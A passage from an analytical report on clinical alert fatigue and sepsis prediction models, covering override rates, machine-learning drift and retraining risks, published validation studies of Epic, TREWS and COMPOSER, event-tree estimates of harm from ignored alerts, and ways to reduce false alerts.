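The software records how often clinicians override each rule, but the technical team is not responsible for reviewing those records. The team also does not receive the results of investigations into patient harm, even when a rule directly caused the harm. Either gap can allow incorrect alerts to continue.

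Detailed logs are deleted after 30 days. If an update in January caused a month of false alerts and a clinician complained in March, the team could no longer see what the rule had done. Deleting the logs also hides slow changes in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a fall in responses to clinical-trial alerts that, if steady, was less than two percentage points every 30 days, which a team could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

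### What the override rates measure

The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them, so each person manages at least 1,000. If each rule took two hours a year to review, the reviews alone would be more than a full-time job for each person. In slides from March 2026, Thomas and colleagues also report that the system sent 10 million alerts in 30 days, or nearly four every second.

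The slides give two override rates, 85.1% and 92%. The 85.1% rate covers all rules and all agencies that share the system. A handful of rules account for much of it, and several of those concern business processes, not clinical care. The 92% rate includes informational messages whose only button is "OK", although a clinician who clicks it had no other choice and may have used the information. Nobody at the VA has the job of calculating the rate for clinical alerts that call for a decision.

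Thomas and colleagues treat these figures as the nuisance rate, which assumes that nobody ever overrode a true alert. This contradicts their own scenarios, in which the failure in UCA-10 can occur through an override and a clinician can dismiss an alert without realising that it was useful.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts shows how much the assumption can hide. Suppose the software records 920 overrides, of which 250 are clicks on "OK". The other 750 alerts required a decision, and clinicians overrode 670 of them and accepted 80. Reviewers then examine the patients' records and judge that 60 of the 670 overridden alerts and all 80 of the accepted ones were true.

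| | Overrides counted as nuisance alerts | Alerts reviewed individually |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts counted | 1,000 | 750 |
| True alerts | 80 (8%) | 140 (19%) |
| True alerts that clinicians overrode | 0 | 60 (43% of true alerts) |

The real VA figures could be better or worse than these. In the Seoul sample of Park and colleagues, the share in the last row was just over half. The error can also run in the other direction, because when a VA clinician accepts an impossible task to reach the next screen, that nuisance alert is counted as a good one in the override rate.

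Mislabelled data could itself cause harm. The control diagram in the slides labels the statistics on ignored rules "false positives". A team that took this literally might remove a rule about a dangerous drug interaction because clinicians overrode it 95% of the time, even if some of the overridden alerts were correct. Thomas and colleagues recommend asking clinicians why they reject an alert, which would help prevent this mistake. Their main finding, that nobody monitors the alerts, doesn't depend on the override rates.

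### An analysis for a machine-learning alert

People can learn to distrust a trained model just as they can a fixed rule, so the scenario of lost trust applies to machine learning with little change, but a trained model adds further causes. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, including a linear regression model in the Netherlands that predicts bloodstream infections in premature babies. They identified one kind of loss scenario they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than the safeguards around it change.

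"Unique" is too strong, because rule updates also caused incorrect alerts at the VA. Those updates, however, were edits that someone made and others can read. A model's accuracy can change without anyone editing it, and retraining can alter its output for many kinds of patient at once without leaving a readable list of what changed.

Other researchers have used STPA to study how clinicians work with AI. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and automation bias among the possible causes of unsafe actions. Learned distrust would fit under a broader cause on the list, a mismatch between the clinician's understanding and the system's.

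For the hypothetical ward, an analyst could write this unsafe control action: the night nurse does not assess a patient within 30 minutes when the patient has an untreated infection and the model has sent a correct alert. This leads to the hazard that a deteriorating patient is not assessed. The following three scenarios could explain the missed assessment, and each depends on the alert coming from a trained model.

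In one example of drift, a model has learned from old records that patients who had a certain blood test were more likely to deteriorate, because doctors ordered it only when they were worried. The hospital then starts giving the test to everyone. The model's scores rise for healthy patients, and its specificity falls from 90% to 80%. For every 1,000 patients it now sends 16 true alerts and 196 false ones, so its PPV drops from 14% to under 8%. The nurses notice and stop answering. Two months later the supplier corrects the fault and the PPV returns to 14%, but nobody tells the nurses, who keep ignoring the alerts. The extra blood tests would not have affected a rule that sent an alert whenever a patient's pulse passed 120.

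Nurses have learned that alerts about patients who have just had bowel surgery are nearly always false, because the model misclassifies pain as infection. The supplier retrains the model on more surgical patients, and a third of these alerts are now true. The alerts look the same on the phone, and nobody tells the nurses about the update, so the nurse dismisses the alert based on a belief that was correct for the previous version. Experienced nurses are more prone to this error, because a nurse in her first week would not have learned to discount these alerts.

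**Ignored alerts in the training data.** Suppose nurses ignore eight of the model's 16 true alerts, and five of those eight patients recover without anyone recording that they were ill. The hospital's records then show only 11 true alerts out of 114, a PPV of just under 10% instead of 14%. The team reports this figure to the nurses, who take it as proof that they were right to distrust the alerts. The supplier also uses the records to train the next version, which learns to give similar patients lower scores. Some of them will then trigger no alert, so the model will miss the kind of case that nurses previously ignored. An alert based on a fixed rule would not change in this way, because it isn't trained on the records.

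The analyst can then write a requirement for each scenario:

| Cause | Controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Hospital team that runs the model | Shall check the PPV when a change in routine affects the model's data, and shall tell nurses when a fault has been corrected |
| Retraining | Supplier and hospital team | Shall compare the old and new versions on the same patients, and shall tell nurses for which patients the alerts have changed |
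| Ignored alerts in the training data | Team that prepares the data | Shall not record a patient as well merely because nobody assessed the patient after an alert |

None of these requirements applies to the nurse, although the unsafe control action was hers. STPA does not calculate how likely each scenario is, so a hospital that cannot meet all three requirements at once needs data from its own wards to decide which to meet first.

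## Estimating the risk, worked through for sepsis alerts

A hospital can estimate the harm from ignored alerts with an event tree, which follows a group of patients through a series of steps and records how many pass each one. Sepsis suits the method because hospitals have run machine-learning alerts for it for years and researchers have published figures for most of the steps. Here is a tree with invented numbers for 100 patients who have sepsis:

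| Step | Share who pass it | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has sepsis | | 100 |
| The model sends an alert | 60% | 60 |
| Someone acts on the alert | 70% | 42 |
| The action comes in time to help | 67% | 28 |
| The patient does better than without the alert | 25% | 7 |

Each percentage applies only to the patients who passed the previous step. The model missed 40 patients. Another 32 did not get timely help, because nobody acted on 18 of the alerts and help came too late after 14. If prompt action would have helped one in four of these 32 patients too, about eight suffered avoidable harm. In ISO 14971's formula, the steps up to timely action determine P1 and the last step determines P2.

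In this tree, 42 of the 100 patients had a true alert that somebody acted on. That share is the system's effective sensitivity:

Effective sensitivity = sensitivity × response rate to true alerts

The formula needs the response rate to true alerts, but an alert log usually gives the rate for all alerts. The two rates differ if staff can recognise some false alerts at a glance.

### Why a lower threshold can help fewer patients

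A hospital that worries about missed cases may lower its alert threshold. Suppose this raises sensitivity from 60% to 80%, but the extra false alerts reduce the response to true alerts from 70% to 30%:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Response to true alerts | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Lower | 80% | 30% | 24% |

For every 100 patients with sepsis, the lower threshold flags 20 more, but staff act on alerts for 18 fewer. Someone who compared the two settings by sensitivity alone would choose the worse one. The hospital would have gained from the change only if the response rate had stayed above 42 ÷ 80, or 52.5%. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% helps as long as the response rate falls by less than a quarter of its original value.

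Staff may not react as strongly as this. In the ward example, PPV was 14% at the lower threshold and 20% at the higher one. If nurses responded to alerts at a rate equal to the PPV, as most participants did in the 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, effective sensitivity would be nearly the same at both thresholds, about 11% at the lower and 12% at the higher. Wickens and colleagues found no drop in response among the air traffic controllers they studied. A hospital therefore needs its own response rates at both thresholds to tell which one helps more patients.

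### Epic's first sepsis model

The early steps of the tree have the best evidence because researchers can study a model's accuracy without knowing what staff did. In 2018 Epic, the company that made UCSF's ordering software, released a machine-learning model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations in total, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, so the model missed 1,709. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%.

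Effective sensitivity cannot exceed sensitivity, so even if staff had acted on every alert, the model would not have helped two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. With a response rate of 70%, effective sensitivity would have been 23%.

That result would have required a heavy workload. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. An Epic spokesperson disputed the study's conclusions and said the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives.

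Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked those reports against alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the model sent 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

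Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not check how many were. Nurses may have had more alerts than they could answer, whether or not they trusted them. Like the inhibition of the warning system at Guam, the pause blocked every alert, so the model's effective sensitivity was zero while it lasted.

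### Epic's current model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The poor results from Michigan were therefore still relevant to many hospitals.

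However, they are not a fair guide to the new model. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which the Epic Sepsis Model had an average C-statistic of 0.65, and quotes Epic's reply that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version had a C-statistic between 0.82 and 0.92. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of cases, PPV was 13% to 26% for the second version and 7% to 14% for the first.

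Two other groups tested the second version silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used Epic's standard model at three Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, used a locally trained model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals.

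| | Tufts | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays and emergency visits | 31,951 | 227,091 | 198,494 |
| Share with sepsis | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 82% |
| PPV per stay | 14.5% | 13% to 26% | 11% |
| Median warning before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 2 hours | 1.9 to 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |

The 60% sensitivity excludes some patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before standard blood count results were available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients. At Michigan, they made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

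The PPVs in the table also make the alerts look more accurate than they would to a nurse. They count each stay once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and sepsis begins on Wednesday evening. A count by stay records one success, but a nurse who looked for sepsis after each alert would have found nothing on Monday or Tuesday.

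Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. Measured this way, PPV at Tufts was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one instead of six. The C-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.62. In the four-system study, clinicians would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

The relevant PPV depends on how a hospital delivers its alerts. By the threshold formula, answering an alert with a 14.5% chance of being true is worthwhile if the benefit of answering a true alert is more than six times the harm of answering a false one. With a 4% chance, the benefit must be more than 24 times the harm. Alerts may therefore be worth answering if the system sends one per stay, but not if it repeats them.

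Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for a few hours, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the C-statistic dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, had silenced the later true ones.

### The source of the 13% figure

These studies cover the second step of the tree but not the third. Staff at Tufts and Mass General Brigham never saw the alerts, and Wong and colleagues did not report how often staff in their four systems responded.

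For the third step, the opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The article cites a study for this figure, but Yale New Haven Health (2024) describes that study as a comparison of the accuracy of six early-warning scores, a different subject.

Epic's sepsis model sent more than 140,000 alerts at Yale New Haven's health system in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner there, presented the figure in a talk about the system's alerts. AgileMD sells eCART, a competing score that Yale New Haven had adopted, and Sepsis Alliance's *AgileMD Sponsored Webinar* states that the sponsor determined the content. The figure may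 well be accurate, since it came from the health system's own employee, but AgileMD had a commercial reason to publish it.

Even if the 13% is accurate, it measures how often staff acknowledged alerts, which is different from the response rate that the formula needs. A nurse can acknowledge an alert and do nothing, or go straight to the patient without acknowledging it. The figure also includes false alerts, and it counts alerts rather than patients. If each flagged patient triggered eight alerts and staff acknowledged only one, the rate would be 12.5% even though staff had responded to every patient. Johnson also reported that nurses completed the eCART checks for more than 90% of flagged patients. That is a share of patients, so comparing it with the 13% may exaggerate the difference between the two systems.

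The figure can still serve as a pessimistic value. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, note that the reported response rates for most decision-support systems are between 6% and 45% of alerts, so 13% would not be unusual.

### A sepsis alert that most clinicians answered

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins responded far more often to another machine-learning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It marks a patient with an icon in the electronic record, and a doctor or advanced practice provider can open the icon and record whether the patient has sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use in five hospitals over two years. Two of the researchers are entitled to income from the company that licenses the system.

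TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters, and about a quarter of those flagged had sepsis. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. These percentages are a poor measure of whether clinicians agreed with the alert. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of all the patients they evaluated, but in 71% of the evaluated patients who had it, so the response to all alerts can differ greatly from the response to correct ones.

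The system's effective sensitivity depends on what counts as acting:

| What happened | Share of the 9,805 patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| TREWS sent an alert | 82% |
| A clinician evaluated it at some point | About 77% |
| A clinician confirmed sepsis at some point | 55% |
| A clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours | About 42% |

The last figure is based on the assumption that clinicians evaluated patients with sepsis as quickly as they evaluated other patients, which fits the similar rates that Henry and colleagues found. It may underestimate treatment, since a clinician could treat a patient without filling in the form.

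Clinicians read some true alerts and then dismissed them. Among 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a prompt evaluation and received antibiotics for at least four days (or until they died or left for other care), clinicians dismissed 712 alerts, or 29%. A log that counted acknowledgements would record all 712 as successes. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or if the alert came in the evening or at night.

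Distrust may have contributed to the slower responses. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, and more likely if they had recently used the system. But workload could explain the first result, and a general liking for new tools could explain the second. In the separate interviews by Henry and colleagues, clinicians who wondered about acting before symptoms appeared said they might be persuaded by trial results, or by dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis.

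The high response rate does not show how staff would respond to Epic's model. TREWS sent fewer false alerts than many earlier systems, and Wong and colleagues note that TREWS, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch have generally had better reported accuracy than the second version of Epic's model.

### Patients whom staff would have treated anyway

Ignoring an alert does no harm if staff are already treating the patient correctly, so counting every ignored true alert as harm would make the estimate far too high.

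In the Michigan study, 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the first Epic model missed still received timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* reports that 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 180 of the 843 true alerts, or 21%. For the other 79%, answering the alert could have changed little about the timing of antibiotics, unless the alert itself had prompted the treatment.

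The first model may often have repeated what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy was no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

The second version depends less on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which clinicians often order when they suspect sepsis. The C-statistic fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the model correctly flagged cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order. In the analysis by Dutta and colleagues, the C-statistic did not fall when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before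 the first lactate order.

Ignoring one of the newer alerts could harm a patient more, because they more often come before anyone suspects sepsis. But seven hours' warning won't necessarily lead to treatment seven hours earlier, since a doctor who examines a patient early may find no sign of infection yet and reasonably decide to wait.

A randomised trial gives a more direct measure, because it shows what happens to similar patients without the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with standard care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, and about 60% did without it. So for every 100 of these patients, about 60 would have received antibiotics that quickly anyway, and the alert added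 about eight.

### Why lower mortality after a prompt response does not prove harm

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, summarises a study of 6,877 TREWS patients with sepsis that suggests responses to alerts matter. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This association does not establish that every 100 alerts without a prompt confirmation caused about three deaths.

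That conclusion would hold only if the two groups had the same chance of survival apart from the response to the alert. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or late response, and the causes of a late response can themselves endanger patients. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might answer alerts late and also give worse care in other ways. Patients whose alerts were answered late may also have been sicker. In the adoption study by Henry and colleagues, clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts for patients with severe acute illness, who were more likely to die regardless of the response.

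A hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged patients shows that such differences could produce the whole result. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Of the 1,000 patients, 600 have typical symptoms and a 12% risk of death, and 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group but only 40% for the second:

| | Typical symptoms | Confusing symptoms | Mortality |
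|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 480 | 160 | 14.0% |
| No prompt confirmation | 120 | 240 | 17.3% |

In the table, mortality is 3.3 points lower after prompt confirmation, even though confirmation prevented no deaths. The TREWS researchers adjusted for such differences, so their result is stronger evidence than this raw comparison. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which may not show that a patient looked unwell or that two nurses were off sick.

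Antibiotic timing offers a rough check on how much of the mortality difference came from the response to alerts. Henry and colleagues found that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter after prompt confirmation. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a 1.85-hour reduction in delay would lower mortality by about 7%, compared with the 18.7% relative difference in TREWS. Faster antibiotics would then explain about 1.2 of the 3.3 percentage points. Fluids, closer observation, other care and differences between the patients may explain some of the rest. The 4% figure comes from observational research too, so this check can't establish how much of the difference the response caused.

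Studies of whole alert systems have a similar weakness. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. But a hospital that introduces alerts may also train its staff and change its treatment rules, and either could save lives even if nobody read the alerts.

### A range for the estimate

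The evidence is enough for a rough estimate of how many deaths follow from failure to act on the second Epic model's alerts. The estimate multiplies three inputs for every 1,000 patients with sepsis:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the model sends an alert | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| True alerts without a timely response | 27% | 48% | 87% |
| Extra deaths per 100 such alerts | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
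| Deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis | 0.5 | 3.5 | 24 |

The sensitivity values come from the tests of the second version. Nobody has published that version's response rate to true alerts, so the values in the second row come from other systems. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians did not evaluate 27% of alerts within three hours, and by the calculation above they did not promptly confirm about 48% of the true ones. The 87% is the share of alerts that staff at Yale New Haven did not acknowledge, and all the faults of that figure apply here too.

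The high value for extra deaths is the whole TREWS difference, on the assumption that the response caused all of it. The middle value is only the part that faster antibiotics might explain. The low value is based on the assumptions that only 21% of flagged patients would otherwise get antibiotics late, as at Michigan, that the delay is three hours, and that mortality is 10%, roughly the in-hospital figure for patients with sepsis in the four-system study. A three-hour delay would add about 1.25 deaths per 100 late-treated patients, or about 0.3 per 100 flagged patients.

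The estimate therefore ranges from about 0.5 to 24 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis. The top of the range is correct only if every pessimistic value is, and the true number could be zero if responding to the alerts does not improve survival. The range also includes deaths from inaction for any reason, such as lack of time. If learned distrust caused a quarter of the missing responses, it would account for a little under one death per 1,000 in the middle estimate.

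Changing one input at a time, while the other two stay at their middle values, shows which matters most:

| Input changed | Deaths per 1,000 at its low value | Deaths per 1,000 at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the model sends an alert | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| True alerts without a timely response | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Extra deaths per 100 such alerts | 0.9 | 9.5 |

The estimate depends most on the number of extra deaths per ignored alert, which changes it by a factor of about 11, compared with about three for the response rate. A hospital can measure its response rate from its own records, but measuring the effect on deaths would take a very large trial. To reliably detect a difference of 1.2 percentage points, researchers would need about 16,000 flagged patients with sepsis in each of two groups, even if staff acted on every alert they saw. That is about four times as many as TREWS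 flagged in five hospitals over two years.

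## Reducing the hazard without creating overtrust

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training only for the risk that remains. A safer design helps a tired nurse even if she forgets her training. This order also suits the problem of distrust, because reducing false alerts gives staff a reason to respond, whereas reminding them to take alerts seriously means asking them to respond the same way however reliable the alerts are.

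### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts that staff can answer properly in the time they have. Refineries and chemical plants already work with such limits. Their main documents are EEMUA 191, a British guide, the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. All three deal with control-room alarms, not machine learning. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together:

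| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Split by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | A large deviation from this split |

The first target is based on the estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees, so they are informed judgements rather than experimental results. The IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to adjust the targets. For a nurse, one alert every ten minutes would mean 72 in a 12-hour shift, which would leave no time for giving medicines. But a hospital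 can use the same method by timing a proper response and counting the hours staff can spare.

Suppose a hospital keeps one response nurse on duty at all times to handle every alert about the 1,000 ward patients. Each visit takes 20 minutes, which allows 72 visits a day. At the lower of the two thresholds in the original example, the model sends 114 alerts, 16 of them true. At the higher threshold, it sends 61 alerts, 12 of them true.

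| Policy | Alerts | Visits | Deteriorating patients visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, alerts answered in random order | 114 | 72 | About 10 |
| Higher threshold | 61 | 61 | 12 |
| Lower threshold, highest scores answered first | 114 | 72 | About 13 |

More patients get help at the higher threshold than when the nurse answers alerts at random at the lower one, although the model detects four fewer patients. This happens even if she trusts the alerts, because she runs out of time. Answering the highest-scoring alerts first helps slightly more patients still, but it assumes that she can compare a whole day's alerts before she starts.

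Real alerts also come in bursts, for example when the morning's blood results arrive, so an alert budget needs a limit for busy periods as well as an average. After investigating a chemical release and fire, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) asked for ISA-18.2, the process industry's alarm standard, to include targets for each individual flood of alarms, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. The recommendation was still open in May 2025.

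A hospital can also reduce the number of alerts staff receive by removing those that call for no action. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal "requiring a timely response", and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that every alarm should have a defined response. Many hospital alerts would not meet these criteria. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 clinicians in Pennsylvania, one of whom described dismissing sepsis prompts "just to get it off the screen" when the treatment plan was already settled.

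Some industrial evidence suggests that cutting alarms helps. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) describes an Egyptian gas plant where alarms fell from 400 to eight every ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to six a year. ABB sells alarm management services, and the plant may have made other improvements at the same time. Even after the reduction, the plant's alarm rate was well above the target.

The new risk is that more deteriorating patients trigger no alert. If the alerts become more believable, staff may also overtrust the system by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. The hospital therefore has to keep its routine observations and make someone responsible for the threshold and its review. Nobody at the VA had that responsibility for its alert rules.

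### Letting a model abstain

A threshold treats every score as equally dependable, but a model is more likely to be wrong about a patient unlike those in its training data. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, can withhold a score. Using a technique called conformal prediction, it first compares the patient's data with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the data resemble neither closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and sends no alert. The cause may be a data error, missing tests or an unfamiliar kind of patient.

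*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction algorithm trained and tested on the records of 515,720 patients from two health systems. It abstained from about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. At the health system not used for training, it gave 86% fewer false alarms in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department than a simpler neural network.

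The PPV barely changed, however, rising from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. The researchers compared the models at a fixed sensitivity of 80%, where such a large cut in false alarms should have raised the PPV far more, so the two measures probably count alerts differently. Fewer false alerts save a nurse time, but in the learning model, how much she trusts the next alert depends on the share of alerts that are true.

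Abstaining can also suppress a true alert. In the median patient group, COMPOSER abstained throughout the critical period for 1.1% of patients with sepsis. Staff might also take a missing alert to mean that the patient is at low risk, when the model has made no estimate. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these cases by cause, so that missing data could prompt a blood test, for example. But a message about every indeterminate case would replace many of the alerts that abstaining had prevented.

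*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) followed COMPOSER's first five months in two San Diego emergency departments. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to involve a doctor. There were 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without acknowledging them and selected "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half. Their responses stayed consistent throughout the five months.

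This is far better than the 13% acknowledgement rate for Epic's model at Yale New Haven, and the small number of alerts may be one reason. But five months is a short time for fatigue to develop, and an acknowledgement doesn't prove that a nurse made the call. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, so the study cannot show whether the high response came with overtrust.

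### Adding a second model as a filter

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes San Diego's next version, COMPOSER-LLM, which uses a large language model to check uncertain alerts. COMPOSER's score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Separate calculators then rank the possible diagnoses. For these scores, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

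| | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 1,746 past emergency visits | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| PPV, same visits | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Sensitivity, 754 visits during live use | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV, same visits | 25.1% | 58.2% |

On the past visits, false alerts in a 20-bed unit would have fallen from about three every four hours to one every six hours. Some of the remaining false alerts may still have been useful. Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert came.

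About 17% of the past visits involved sepsis, compared with about 3% of hospital stays in the tests of Epic's second version. If the percentages count each visit once and the filter's error rates stayed the same, its PPV would fall from 53% to about 16% at the lower prevalence. The fall might be smaller, because many of the additional patients without sepsis would be easier to rule out. Even so, a hospital should not expect half of its alerts to be true, as they were in San Diego.

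Even with equal sensitivity, the two versions may also find different patients. COMPOSER alone sent alerts at scores of 0.6 or higher, whereas the filter is applied to patients scoring 0.5 or higher, so it can add some true alerts while removing others. Because it looks for a suspected infection in the notes, it may remove alerts about patients whose infection nobody has yet suspected, who are the patients an alert could help most.

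*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares clinicians' responses to alerts at two emergency departments before and after the filter was added. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts without the filter and 18% to 22% with it, a statistically significant drop after adjustment for the season and other factors. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but that difference was not statistically significant.

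The result suggests that clinicians found the alerts more believable, but it doesn't measure their response to true alerts. They might have become more willing to accept every alert, including false ones. The figures also don't show a lighter workload. The abstract reports 2,539 alert events in the 20 months before the change (about 127 a month) and 1,978 in the eight months after it (about 247 a month). Those counts may not cover every alert, since Boussina and colleagues reported 235 a month when COMPOSER was new.

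### Suppressing repeats and ranking alerts

Muting repeat alerts reduces their number without changing the model, but it can also silence a correct alert. If a patient's walk to the bathroom triggers a false alert at 10 p.m., the hospital might mute further alerts about him for eight hours. When an infection pushes his score over the threshold at 2 a.m., the nurse hears nothing until 6 a.m. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour silence left Epic's model barely better than chance, which suggests that this danger is real.

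Process plants let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. ABB lists a target of zero unauthorised suppressions. A time limit and an authorisation requirement would both have helped at Guam, where the warning system stayed inhibited. For a model that calculates a score, a hospital could also end the suppression early if the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert.

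A hospital can also suppress alerts that don't fit the patient. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) cites a study of drug alerts for patients with kidney problems at several American hospitals. Alerts tailored to the patient's situation were associated with fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. Hospitals should aim to reduce inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides, because the total could also fall if doctors accepted bad advice.

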